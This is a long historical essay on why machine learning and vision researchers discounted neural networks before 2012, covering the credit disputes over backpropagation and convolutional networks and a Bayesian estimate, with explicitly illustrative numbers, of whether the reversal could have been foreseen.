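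By 2012 there was no sign of prejudice against neural networks at ICML. That spring, months before AlexNet, the conference accepted 13 of the 29 submissions in a category for neural networks and deep learning, or 45%, compared with about 27% overall and 26% for kernel methods. It rejected all seven submissions in a separate category called "neural networks", but at a 27% acceptance rate that would happen by chance about one time in nine. The acceptance rate for the two categories combined was at least 36%.

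Vision conferences resisted neural networks for longer. LeCun, who wrote to the CVPR organisers in the same months, said in an interview summarised by KDnuggets that reviewers didn't know convolutional networks. He added that learning features went against the philosophy of a field in which many people had built careers on designing them. The evidence for prejudice is therefore strongest for machine learning conferences around 2000 and for vision conferences up to 2012. Its main effect may have been on students. Those who expect rejection pick another topic, and then nobody runs the experiments that could change reviewers' minds.

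Lack of money is a weaker explanation. According to Communications of the ACM, grants for AI became harder to get after the boom in expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) collapsed at the end of the 1980s, and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. This decline affected AI in general, so it can't explain why researchers preferred one learning method to another. Neural network researchers also had funding from DARPA, which paid for LeCun's off-road robots, and from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which supported the group around Hinton.

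### Separate conferences

Over the same period AI split into specialised fields. Two general conferences had dominated in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s researchers were spread over about a dozen, on subjects such as robots, vision and neural networks. According to the Communications of the ACM column, the revival of networks took place largely outside the elite AI groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The separation was mutual, and when the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee in 2011, few were interested.

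If these boundaries kept opinion from changing, we would expect each success to have convinced specialists in its own area and stayed unknown elsewhere. The handwriting contests of 2009 fit this pattern well, because the groups that took up LSTM afterwards already worked on reading documents.

Generalists knew about the older successes, so ignorance doesn't explain why those results failed to change opinion. Vapnik and LeCun had worked in the same group, and SVM researchers tested SVMs on MNIST. Mitchell, who did not work mainly on networks, would vote for ALVINN, a network that drove a van, as the application of the decade for the 1980s. Researchers could evidently admire such a network and still see no reason to use one.

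The best-known citation study compares neural networks with symbolic AI. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) covers 106,278 "connectionist" publications, on neural networks, and 65,522 "symbolic" ones, on subjects such as expert systems and logic programming. Its timeline tracks the ratio between the numbers of cited publications in the two sets. SVMs and Bayesian networks belong to neither set, so the ratio could have risen throughout the years when neural networks were losing ground to them.

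The connectionist set also comes from a search for terms like "artificial neural network" in the Web of Science, which covers all the sciences, so an engineer who used a small network to model a chemical plant would count as much as a NIPS author. Cardon and colleagues write that the symbolic movement long mocked and ostracised networks. That fits the 1970s and 1980s, when AI textbooks left networks out, but Mitchell says that probabilistic methods later displaced them. A yearly count of the methods used in NIPS and CVPR papers would measure the decline much more directly.

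### Code that failed quietly

SVMs were easy to try because free programs such as SVMlight and LIBSVM were available by 2001, and with a Gaussian kernel the user had only two numbers to set, the penalty $C$ and the kernel's width. Convolutional networks, by contrast, were developed on private software. LeCun told Mitchell that he and Bottou wrote their own Lisp interpreter to control their network simulator, and that he added weight sharing to it before his first convolutional experiments in Toronto, around 1988. Hinton thought LeCun was doing nothing because LeCun spent all his time programming.

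Simard and colleagues explain why the code was awkward. In a row of five units, a filter three units wide fits in three positions. The middle unit feeds all three positions, its neighbours feed two each, and the end units feed one each. A program that collects the error signal for each lower unit therefore has to treat the edges as special cases. They reversed the calculation so that each upper unit sends its error down to three lower ones, which was somewhat slower but much simpler.

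Bugs were also hard to notice, because a network with a bug may still learn reasonably well. The Microsoft group tested for them by changing an input or a weight by a tiny amount, measuring how the output changed, and comparing that with the value the backward pass had calculated. Someone without such a test could write a faulty convolutional network, get mediocre results and blame the method. Simard and colleagues wrote that research had slowed because people thought training needed "arcane black magic".

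Neural networks were awkward to use, but making them easier did not persuade the vision community. Microsoft's recipe was public from 2003, yet no convolutional network was among the leading entries in the PASCAL or ImageNet contests before 2012. Word embeddings better support the view that awkwardness held neural networks back, since they became popular only once word2vec offered downloadable code, although word2vec was also far quicker to train.

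### Computing time

Slow training is unlikely to have driven opinion, although the MIT lecturer listed it among the questions about networks. Networks fell out of favour in years when computers were getting much faster. Simard and colleagues estimated in 2003 that hardware was 1.5 orders of magnitude (about 30 times) faster than eight years earlier. LeNet-5 and the NORB network had also both needed less computation than SVMs.

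*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) reproduces an OpenAI chart of the computation used to train landmark systems, including ALVINN and LeNet-5. Until 2012 the amount doubled about every two years, in line with improvements in chips. After 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months, or about 130-fold in two years. Chips did not improve nearly that fast, so most of the change came from people deciding to spend more. The chart covers only systems that seemed important in hindsight, but the change after 2012 is very large. The cost of computing lowered expectations for networks before 2012, but low expectations did at least as much to limit spending on them.

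### A taste for proof

Machine learning researchers cared about the SVM's theory, which belonged to a tradition older than SVMs. Mitchell dates its start to 1984, when Leslie Valiant framed learning in a way that made it possible to prove how many examples a program needs. That number depends on how much error and what risk of failure one will accept, and on the complexity of the rules the program can choose from. By that reasoning, a network with more weights than training examples looked like a poor choice.

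Shalizi's later notes suggest that this was a real puzzle, not just an excuse. In 2022, his list of important things nobody yet understands included why networks do well on new examples even though they could memorise random data. In 2023, he added that training by small downhill steps works surprisingly well, given how irregular the error surface is. He wrote that he would "eat some crow" if the reason turns out to be that optimisation is just radically easier than people thought.

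A preference for proofs can't be the whole explanation, though. Vision researchers adopted SIFT and HOG, which came with no theorems, and the deformable part model had no guarantee of finding the best solution either. LeCun's reviewers reportedly wanted insight into design, which is different from a proof, and a system built from hand-designed parts could provide that insight.

### The choice of test

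Dotan and Milli argue more generally that researchers committed to a method also hold views about which problems matter and what counts as a better solution. They draw two curves of performance against the amount of data, in which method A does better on small datasets and method B on large ones, so the choice of benchmark determines which method wins. Caltech-101 was a small dataset, and ImageNet shifted the comparison to large datasets.

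This explains much of what happened with photographs but less of what happened with digits, where neural networks and other methods performed almost equally well even with 60,000 examples. The new test, ImageNet, also came from outside neural network research, since Li built it without networks in mind.

Mitchell's lecture gives a related reason for the indifference. He says that in the 2000s many researchers came to think their algorithms were good enough and that the bottleneck was data and computing. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a 2009 paper by three Google researchers, summed up this view. Neural network researchers agreed about the need for data and computing, but a vision researcher who also thought the existing algorithms were good enough would keep the SVM and collect more pictures.

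### Ignored, thought narrow, or turned away

The successes did not all meet the same fate, and the explanations above apply to different ones.

| Success | Reception outside its own specialists |
|---|---|
| ALVINN | Well known, sometimes admired, rarely copied |
| Check reader and digit records | Known, but thought narrow |
| Neural language models | Known in speech and translation, but costly for the gain |
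| Collobert and Weston's language system, 2007 and 2008 | Language researchers resisted it, and a machine learning conference took it |
| Handwriting contests, 2009 | Mostly ignored |
| Scene parsing, 2012 | Vision reviewers scored it very low, and ICML took it |

Only two rows show outright hostility. In both, a network replaced features that researchers in the judges' own field had spent years designing. Machine learning researchers, who had no such features to defend, accepted both pieces of work. The judges' stake in their own methods probably contributed to the hostility, but the 2007 language paper also misused the field's standard measures.

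Researchers most often knew about the earlier successes but thought they were narrow. A person without prejudice could reach that judgment, because it depends on how much a digit reader or a road follower proves. According to Hinton, Malik and Zisserman made concessions after AlexNet, which is some evidence that sceptics like them had reached their judgment without prejudice.

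## Who deserves the credit

Much of what people remember about the networks the field ignored comes from researchers who want credit for building them. In June 2015 Schmidhuber answered the review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton with *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. In nine points he accused the three of citing one another heavily and leaving out the people who had the ideas first. He holds that "the inventor of an important method should get credit for inventing it", that someone who popularises it should get credit only for that, and that anyone who reinvents a method and later learns of the earlier work must acknowledge it. He extended the argument in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), which he revised in December 2025.

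LeCun answered online, and a Chinese blog post, *深度学习大神也撕逼?*, preserves the text. He declined to go through the nine points and compared neural networks with aircraft. He wrote that many people had the right sort of ideas and that before 1903 several machines flew more or less well, but that the Wright brothers get most of the credit because they built the first fully controllable aeroplane. He asked of helicopters, "Who should get credit? Leonardo da Vinci?"

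Schmidhuber usually credits whoever first published an idea, while LeCun credits whoever first made it work. Prizes often go to whoever persuaded the field, even if that person did neither.

### Backpropagation under three tests

Backpropagation is a good case for comparing these tests, because most of the dates are well documented.

| Year | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 to 1962 | Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus | Calculated backwards through the stages of a controlled process |
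| 1967 | Amari and his student Saito | Trained a network with two adjustable layers by small downhill steps |
| 1970 | Linnainmaa | Described the general, efficient method in a master's thesis, with FORTRAN code |
| 1974 | Werbos | Discussed an early version in a doctoral thesis |
| 1982 | Werbos | Published its use for neural networks |
| 1982 | Rumelhart | Reinvented it |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | Showed in *Nature* that it creates useful features in hidden units |

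Credit based on publication depends on what counts as the idea. The chain rule dates from a 1676 manuscript by Leibniz, but Schmidhuber points out that backpropagation is an efficient way of applying the rule to a large network. A slower method is to change each weight slightly in turn, run the network again and see how the error changes. For LeNet-5, that would take 60,000 extra runs per example, while backpropagation takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

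The control engineers of the early 1960s already calculated derivatives backwards, but according to Schmidhuber their calculations did not exploit missing connections. When each unit is connected to only a small patch of an image, most of the possible connections are missing. For a layer of 5 by 5 filters on MNIST digits, a program that included every possible connection would do 31 times as much multiplication as it needed to. Linnainmaa's method avoids this, so he has the best claim to the general procedure, though he was studying rounding errors, not neural networks.

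If the credit is for the idea of training neural networks with backpropagation, the claim belongs to Paul Werbos. Liu, in *Backstory of backpropagation*, dates his discovery to 1971 and says he was frustrated whenever he tried to publish it, until about 1982. Schmidhuber also dates the publication to 1982 and denies that Werbos's 1974 thesis contained the neural network version. Marcus, in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, defends Werbos's priority and says he marketed his work badly.

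The 1986 group has the stronger claim if credit goes to whoever made backpropagation work. LeCun wrote that "no one managed to demonstrate a working instantiation until the mid 80s", and that Rumelhart and Hinton themselves needed several years. Schmidhuber's best counterexample is Amari's 1967 network, which he says learned useful internal features. It shows that someone had trained hidden units earlier, but with a less efficient method than backpropagation. Schmidhuber also notes that computing was about 1,000 times cheaper in 1985 than in 1970. By LeCun's test, people therefore get credit partly for working when machines had become fast enough. Supporters of neural networks made the same excuse for their own lean years, saying that the idea was sound but the computers were too slow.

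There is little dispute about who persuaded the field. Honda's 2019 prize announcement listed backpropagation among the technologies Hinton had created, as Honda's page still shows, and Schmidhuber objected at length. Hinton's reply appears in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020): "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that he and his coauthors had not known this history when they published in 1986. He did claim to have shown clearly that the method learns interesting internal representations, which he said made it popular. He added that he had received too much credit.

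So Linnainmaa and Werbos both have a claim to the idea, depending on how one defines it, while the 1986 authors can claim credit for demonstrating it and bringing it to an audience. Liu largely agrees, giving Linnainmaa "priority but no paternity" because neural network researchers did not get the method from him. Liu is also puzzled that none of the first network researchers found it. One of Liu's guesses is that they used units that were either fully on or fully off. The output of such a unit has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the chain rule gives no direction in which to move the weights. Another guess is that they expected downhill training to get stuck, a belief that returned in the late 1990s and hurt neural network research.

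### Convolutional networks

Kunihiko Fukushima described the Neocognitron, a neural network, in 1979 while working for the Japanese broadcaster NHK. Like the later LeNet-5, it alternated layers of local filters with layers that blurred the position of what the filters found. But it learned without labels or backpropagation. In 1986 Fukushima published a video of such a network recognising handwritten digits.

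In 1987 Alex Waibel, a German researcher working in Japan, used backpropagation to train a network with shared filters. Its input was speech, so the filters slid along one dimension, time. In 1988 Wei Zhang and colleagues, also in Japan, trained a network with filters that slid in two dimensions to recognise characters. Schmidhuber calls theirs the first modern convolutional network, and says that LeCun's journal paper on reading zip codes came later, submitted in 1989. LeCun dates his first convolutional experiments to around 1988, so the two groups were probably working on the idea at about the same time.

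Fukushima therefore has the best claim to the design, and Waibel and Zhang have good claims to having first trained it in the modern way. LeCun's strongest claim is that his group made the design work outside the laboratory, in a machine that banks paid for. Schmidhuber grants that LeCun's team made important improvements, especially for images. In November 2025 Marcus, in *The false glorification of Yann LeCun*, repeated the charge that LeCun had neither invented convolutional networks nor been the first to apply backpropagation to them. The publication dates support this. LeCun's 2015 reply calls convolutional networks "a pretty obvious idea in hindsight" and argues that the hard part is making such ideas work. It also says that AlexNet used many of "my ideas", though Fukushima or Waibel could dispute that the ideas were his.

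### Deep networks without pretraining

Schmidhuber claims that he invented unsupervised pretraining and that his group later proved deep networks could do without it. He dates the invention to his 1991 work on a stack of recurrent networks. The lowest network learned to predict its next input, and each one above learned a compressed version of the information in the one below. In the critique he complains that the 2015 review discusses the pretraining of 2006 without saying how similar it was to his 1991 work. In 2010 his group trained deep plain networks on digits, starting from random weights. He quotes an earlier claim that "nobody in their right mind would ever suggest" plain backpropagation for deep networks, and reports that a reviewer called the 2010 result a "wake-up call to the machine learning community".

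Others had trained deep networks without unsupervised pretraining before the 2010 experiment. In Ukraine in 1965, Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa grew a network one layer at a time, fitting each layer to the correct answers by regression and removing units that did not help on separate data. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had a network of eight layers. LeNet-5 had seven layers and needed no pretraining either. The 2010 experiment made a narrower but still useful contribution by setting a record on a well-known test with plain networks and ordinary backpropagation.

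Schmidhuber writes in his critique that supervised training largely replaced pretraining "after" the 2010 result. The order is right, but there is little evidence that the 2010 result caused the change. LeCun and the AlexNet team both still had faith in pretraining after 2010. The ImageNet contest probably persuaded more people to drop pretraining, because AlexNet had won on photographs without it.

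### The first image contests won on graphics cards

The Lugano group's convolutional network, which Schmidhuber calls DanNet after Dan Cireşan, won four contests before AlexNet won ImageNet.

| Deadline | Contest | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2011 | Chinese handwriting | DanNet |
| 6 August 2011 | Traffic signs | DanNet |
| 1 March 2012 | Outlining nerve cells in microscope images | DanNet |
| 10 September 2012 | Finding dividing cells in breast cancer tissue | DanNet |
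| 30 September 2012 | ImageNet | AlexNet |

Schmidhuber calls DanNet and AlexNet very similar. He also traces AlexNet's simpler activation function to a 1969 paper by Fukushima, and dropout to a 1990 method by Hanson that added randomness to training.

The critique mentions three video contests that entrants won with the help of convolutional networks in 2009, so in his later history, Schmidhuber claims only the first wins by a "pure" deep convolutional network. He credits Jung and Oh with training shallow networks on graphics cards in 2004. He also admits that the 2011 wins came mostly from engineering and from scaling up ideas from the previous century on faster hardware.

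Schmidhuber elsewhere gives priority to whoever published first, but here he points to contest victories. LeCun, who elsewhere credits whoever made a method work, now stresses persuasion. He defends the review's statement that vision and machine learning researchers had largely forsaken convolutional networks before 2012. He wrote that over more than 15 years he had seen countless papers "rejected, published and ignored, and occasionally paid attention to". His group had successes before 2012, but in his view they did not set off a revolution as ImageNet did. He called the credit that AlexNet's authors received well deserved.

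LeCun is right if credit belongs to the work that persuaded the field, since the traffic-sign win did not change the entries or the opinions at the large vision conferences. Schmidhuber's group did win contests first, which supports his claim if credit belongs to whoever first made the method work, but ImageNet was a much harder task than traffic signs.

### The prizes

Bengio, Hinton and LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for conceptual and engineering breakthroughs in deep learning. Schmidhuber published a point-by-point critique of the award's official justification and of the winners' 2021 lecture. He announced it in a post titled *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*. Since the award honoured engineering as well as ideas, proof that someone else published an idea first would weaken the justification but not refute it.

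John Hopfield and Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for "foundational discoveries and inventions" (Physics World, *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics*, 2024). Hopfield's 1982 network settles into a stable state in response to an input, so it can recover a stored pattern from a damaged copy. Amari had published the network's basic equations in 1972. According to Schmidhuber's history, Hopfield's paper republished them and analysed how much such a network can store.

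Schmidhuber called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a statement that Ciavarella reproduces in *Plagiarism in Nobel prize award on Artificial intelligence?*. He said that the winners had republished methods by Ivakhnenko and Amari without citing them, even in later surveys. He repeated the charge in March 2025 in reply to Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), which announced a discussion about the prize. Plagiarism normally means knowingly passing off someone else's work as one's own. Missing citations do not establish that, although his complaint about the later surveys is fair under his own rule.

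The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg also complained, on a mailing list for computational neuroscientists, that others had developed backpropagation before Hinton. Someone in the thread *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* (2024) pointed out that the Nobel committee had instead cited Hinton for the Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random, with probabilities it learns from examples. In an exchange that Grossberg (2024) quotes, another member, Sara Solla, told him that he had complained about credit since the mid-1980s and had ignored Hopfield's 1982 paper, with its 27,946 citations. A citation count is good evidence that a paper persuaded people, but it cannot show who had the idea first.

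The Boltzmann machine would be an odd choice for the prize by LeCun's test. In an interview published by the University of Edinburgh, Hinton calls it "a great idea that never worked that well". He told the University of Toronto's *In his words* that he saw the prize as recognition of the large community that had worked on neural networks for many years, and thanked Rumelhart and Terry Sejnowski.

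LeCun and Schmidhuber have kept arguing about newer work. In a 2022 interview with Analytics India Magazine, LeCun said that Schmidhuber seemed to want all later credit to go to whoever had "the germ of an idea", when real progress takes "a whole chain of contributions". That overstates Schmidhuber's written rule, which also credits popularisers. Schmidhuber later said that JEPA, a design LeCun published in 2022 for predicting abstract descriptions of data, was essentially his own method of 1992. LeCun replied that he had written f(x) = 0 in high school, that every theory is a special case of it, and "Hence, I invented everything", according to the copy of his reply in Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX*.

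In *Five Months in Munich*, an outside assessment from 2026, akmaier takes a middle position. Schmidhuber's claims about 1991 "map cleanly onto today's reference architectures", akmaier finds, but the subtitle is a request not to erase the decades that made those ideas scale.

### Whose successes people remember

The dispute over credit affects the evidence about what the field believed. If researchers had abandoned convolutional networks until 2012, LeCun's persistence looks heroic and ImageNet is the turning point. If the field was already paying attention in 2011, the turning point is the earlier work in Lugano. Each man's account of how the field treated neural networks supports his own claim to credit, so neither is a neutral witness. Schmidhuber also says that most vision researchers knew about DanNet by early 2012. If he is right, they either judged its contest wins too narrow or were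 slow to see what the wins implied.

Schmidhuber is open about his interest. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013) he described himself as "obsessed with proper credit assignment" and invited experts to correct his timeline, and in his history he acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest. The dates he gives are easy to check and mostly hold up, but omissions are much harder to notice. In the critique, he says that his group's recurrent networks beat traditional handwriting recognisers by 2009, but doesn't mention that the same kind of network lost that year's pen-movement contest to Vision Objects. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had a similar blind spot when they traced the revival of deep networks to a group that included themselves. Rival methods have had no such champions, and an SVM from Hitachi that matched the best network on MNIST in 2003 is rarely mentioned in accounts of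 neglected pioneers.

A list of early victories can make an ordinary record look remarkable. Suppose four equally good groups enter each of twelve contests. Any one of them has about a 61% chance of winning three or more. Someone who saw only three of those wins would take them for an unbroken run, though a group would win three contests in a row only one time in 64. Schmidhuber's statement that DanNet won every contest it entered in 2011 and 2012 is stronger evidence than a list of its wins, because it also covers contests that a list could have left out.

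## Was the discounting reasonable, and could the reversal have been seen early

A fair judgment of the sceptics has to count the networks' failures as well as their successes, and only those known at the time. The participants still disagree about whether the sceptics were reasonable. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, a reply to a 2017 talk that compared machine learning to alchemy, LeCun wrote that the field abandoned neural networks for over ten years "despite ample empirical evidence that they worked very well in many situations".

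Malik, the Berkeley sceptic, remembers the evidence differently. In Communications of the ACM, he says the network groups put much of their effort into unsupervised techniques, which brought little success on the benchmarks vision researchers cared about. Those researchers regarded MNIST and CIFAR as toy data sets. But he also says that Caltech-101 and PASCAL VOC, which they did respect, had too few training images for large networks. Networks therefore had little chance of succeeding on the tests that vision researchers took seriously.

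Hinton's explanation, that computers were too slow and labelled data sets too small, partly supports the sceptics. If he is right, an engineer who had to recognise objects in photographs in 1999 was correct to leave networks alone. The sceptics were wrong to treat a temporary obstacle as permanent. LeCun has said something similar about the 1980s, in *Helping robots see the big picture*: "We just did not have the computers that we needed." A reader commenting under the history in Understanding AI goes further, arguing that the conventional wisdom was right because the components of AlexNet did not work until somebody combined them. That holds for photographs, but networks learned to read checks and French handwriting without ImageNet.

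Historians have mostly studied the earlier rejection of networks, after Minsky and Papert's book. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that the official verdict against networks came from the rise of symbolic AI as an established field with its own funding and authority, and that researchers could have read the evidence in more than one way. This explanation, like the study by Cardon and colleagues, is less helpful for 1996 to 2011, when the main rivals were other learning methods and both sides largely accepted the same test scores.

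### A calculation with illustrative numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much the disagreement over each result matters. Take the hypothesis that neural networks would become the leading method in vision, speech and language by about 2020. The alternative is that they would remain useful for reading characters and a few similar jobs. A starting probability of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio $r$:

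$$\text{new odds} = 0.053 \times r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_6, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{\text{new odds}}{1 + \text{new odds}}$$

The ratios below are guesses, meant only to illustrate how far two sensible people could differ. For example, a ratio of 2 for the handwriting contests could mean that such wins had a 60% chance if networks were on their way to dominance and a 30% chance if they were not. The ratio for photographs is below one because networks were more likely to lose to hand-designed features if they would never dominate.

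| Evidence | Cautious observer | Sympathetic observer | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check readers | 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Digit scores | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.36 |
| Photographs | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.40 |
| Driving | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Handwriting contests, 2009 | 2 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Deep networks on graphics cards, 2010 | 2 | 3 | 1.50 |
| All six multiplied | 3.96 | 28.35 | 7.2 |
| **Probability by 2010** | **17%** | **60%** | |

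The two observers' ratios never differ by more than a factor of 1.5 on any result, yet one observer ends up thinking dominance unlikely and the other thinks it more likely than not. The largest differences are on handwriting and graphics cards. If the cautious observer adopted the higher ratios for only those two, the estimate would rise from 17% to 32%. Adopting the higher ratios for the four older results instead would raise it to 40%. Slightly more generous readings of the older results therefore matter more in total than a strong opinion about the newest ones, and agreeing on any one experiment would not have brought the two observers to the same estimate.

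The starting figure matters about as much. With 2% instead of 5%, the results are 7% and 37%, and with 10% they are 31% and 76%. Nobody has counted how many methods with some early success go on to dominate, so 5% is also a guess. People in the 1990s could have argued for a higher or a lower figure. Neural networks had already recovered once, returning "from exile" in the early 1980s (McCain, 2005, *Explorations in Bibliometric Historiography*). But Pennisi, in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, reported that in the late 1980s courses turned students away, companies invested millions of dollars and enthusiasts hoped for a computer that could see, understand speech and learn by example. Someone who remembered those hopes in 1998 had reason to choose a lower figure.

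### Results from the same few laboratories

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each result is just as informative when we already know the others, which is doubtful here. Bell Labs produced the check reader and many of the digit scores, and LeCun went on to lead the work on toy photographs and the DAVE truck. Schmidhuber's group produced both the handwriting wins and the deep networks trained on graphics cards. An unusually skilled group would tend to win twice whether or not its method was about to spread, so its second win is weaker evidence than its first.

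If the digit scores add nothing to the evidence from the check reader, and the graphics card result adds nothing to the evidence from the handwriting contests, leaving out both ratios reduces the estimates to 9% and 25%. The right estimates lie between these and the original figures, because the results were not entirely redundant. Reading joined-up French and training a nine-layer network on digits required different designs and addressed different doubts.

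The six ratios also leave out language models, where gains came from Montreal, Paris, Toronto and Brno. Those laboratories had some ties, but fewer than two projects within one laboratory would have. A ratio of 1.5 for language would raise the original estimates from 17% to 24% and from 60% to 69%. Hindsight, however, biases the estimates upward, because anyone who lists these results today already knows which ones mattered, while an observer in 2010 had to find them among thousands of papers on other methods.

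### The consensus in 1998, 2004 and 2010

The same ratios give a rough estimate for earlier dates.

| Date | Evidence counted | Cautious | Sympathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Checks, digits, driving | 9% | 19% |
| 2004 | The same, plus photographs | 5% | 14% |
| 2010 | All six | 17% | 60% |

In 1998, the sceptics had good reason to prefer SVMs, which had nearly matched the best networks on digit recognition with far less tuning. They also had good reason to think networks would probably not take over. They went too far only when they treated the question as closed, as Vapnik had done in his 1995 bet.

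Scepticism was easiest to justify around 2004. SVMs had matched convolutional networks on MNIST, a faster method had overtaken networks at face detection, and Carnegie Mellon had long since replaced ALVINN with a program that did not learn its features. The best new evidence for networks came from the NORB images of toys, but the SVM they beat there worked from raw pixels. The table's figures for 2004 are slightly too low, because most of the networks' defeats on photographs came between 2005 and 2010. Even so, a 5% estimate of the chance of a reversal was consistent with the results available that year.

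By 2010 the low opinion of networks was harder to defend. Anyone who still put the chance at 5% was in effect treating all the evidence since 1990 as cancelling out, which meant giving almost no weight to the handwriting contests and the deep networks. It was reasonable to keep using SIFT and an SVM on photographs that year, because they worked better. But the field had good reason to want networks tested on ImageNet, and it showed little interest. The 2011 results made that indifference even harder to justify. If the cautious observer gave a likelihood ratio of 2 to the traffic-sign contest and 3 to Microsoft's large gain on telephone speech, the estimate would rise from 17% to 56%, more than a year before AlexNet.

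### One method in several fields

One possible early sign of a reversal, easier to check than a tally of dozens of results, is a single method that wins in several fields without much redesign. The sign was faint by 1995, when backpropagation had produced a digit reader, a road follower and a face detector, but each had its own architecture. It became clear between 2009 and 2011, when the same LSTM design read French and Arabic, and the Lugano group's convolutional networks did well on digits, Chinese characters and traffic signs. By November 2012, students of Hinton's had also won a contest to predict which molecules might make useful drugs (Markoff, 2012, *Scientists See Advances in Deep Learning, a Part of Artificial Intelligence*, New York Times).

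SVMs passed this test earlier and more convincingly. By the early 2000s researchers were running the same free programs on digits, news articles and gene measurements. An observer who relied on this test in 2002 would have backed SVMs, and that would have looked like good judgment for the next ten years.

### A lead that grows with data

A method that does worse on a small data set may improve faster than the winner as the data grows. Suppose method A gets 10% of test examples wrong after training on 1,000 examples, and each doubling of the data removes a fifth of its errors. Method B gets 14% wrong after the same training, but each doubling removes three tenths of its errors.

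| Training examples | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| 8,000 | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| 64,000 | 2.6% | 1.6% |

Someone who compared the two only at 1,000 examples would choose A, but with results at 250 and 500 as well, they could see that B was catching up and estimate where the two would cross.

The evidence for neural networks was mixed for a long time. In 1998, LeCun and his colleagues did not compare how much LeNet-5 and an SVM improved with extra training digits. In language, the lead of Bengio's network over n-gram models shrank as the amount of training text grew. The first fairly clear evidence came around 2011, when networks did much better than hand-designed features on nearly a million Chinese characters, while the hand-designed systems in the ImageNet contest barely improved.

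This sign could have appeared much sooner, because training an SVM on the same 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits as LeNet-5 would have taken little extra work in 1998. But even if the two methods' error curves had crossed on digits, that would not have shown where they would cross on photographs.

### An obstacle that keeps getting cheaper

The main obstacle for neural networks was a lack of computing power, and the price of computing had been falling for decades. If networks in 1998 needed a thousand times more computing power, as Hinton's account suggests, they would have had it by 2008 at the faster of the Lugano group's two growth rates (1,000-fold per decade) and by 2013 at the slower (100-fold per decade). This trend is the earliest sign of the reversal, since LeCun and his colleagues cited it in their 1998 forecast, and the only one that gives even a rough date.

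The cost of labelled photographs followed no such trend and fell suddenly when Li turned to Mechanical Turk. Few people expected much from her data either. According to Understanding AI, a mentor told her in 2007, "I think you've taken this idea way too far", and the 2009 vision conference gave ImageNet a poster instead of a talk. Nvidia's investors disliked its spending on CUDA, and CUDA downloads fell for three years after 2009. A correct forecast in 2004 would therefore have depended on the success of two other unpopular ideas, cheap labels and general-purpose graphics cards.

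Faster computers helped SVMs much less, since their training time grew with at least the square of the number of examples.

### Wins that outsiders judged

Scores are more trustworthy when outsiders run the test. The first clear results of this kind for neural networks came from the ICDAR handwriting contests of 2009, followed by the traffic sign contest of 2011. Outsiders had also run trials of the check reader in 1995, but nobody published the scores.

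Outsiders also judged the contests that networks lost or did not enter. SVMs won at ImageNet in 2010 and 2011, and part-based detectors led at PASCAL VOC. In 2010, someone who counted only wins judged by outsiders would have concluded that networks were best for handwriting and hand-designed features were best for photographs. Both conclusions were correct that year, but they gave no reason to expect that networks would soon be better for photographs too.

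### Methods that had the signs and did not take over

Many methods succeed early and then stall. Three of them show how often these signs would have raised a false alarm.

Expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1980s boom, had impressive early results. In a blind trial published in 1979, outside experts rated the antibiotic choices of a program called MYCIN at least as highly as those of Stanford's specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment credited another, XCON, with saving it tens of millions of dollars a year by working out which parts each customer's order needed. The same idea returned in the 1990s as "business logic", according to Communications of the ACM. The obstacle was the expert time needed to write and correct rules, which did not get cheaper.

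Genetic programming is a better match for neural networks. It starts with random programs, tests them on a task, keeps the best, and mixes and alters their parts to make the next generation. John Koza, its leading advocate, reported dozens of results in the 1990s and 2000s that he judged competitive with human designs, including circuits that people had patented. He also reported that results improved as computers got faster. Starting in 2004, an outside panel awarded prizes for the method's best results, and in 2006 a NASA spacecraft flew with an antenna that an evolutionary program had designed. The method had worked in several fields and mainly required computing power.

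Yet it did not become a general method, probably because faster computers helped it less. Altering a large program at random nearly always makes it worse, and one test yields only a score. In a network, one backward pass indicates how to change every weight. (Since 2023 evolutionary search has produced new mathematical results with a language model proposing the changes, so the verdict on it may still shift.)

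The third case is layer-by-layer pretraining, which helped with digits, speech sounds and photographs until labelled data became plentiful.

| Sign | Neural networks | Expert systems | Genetic programming | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method in several fields | Faintly by 1995, clearly by 2009 to 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lead grows with data | From about 2011 | No | Not shown | No, it shrank |
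| Main obstacle is a falling cost | From the 1990s | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wins judged by outsiders | From 2009 | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

A rule that picked out any method with three of the four signs would have selected neural networks in 2010, and genetic programming too. So one of the three failures would have raised a false alarm. If 5% of methods eventually dominate and all of those show three signs first, while a third of the others also do, then a method with three signs has a chance of

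$$\frac{0.05 \times 1}{0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.33} \approx 14\%$$

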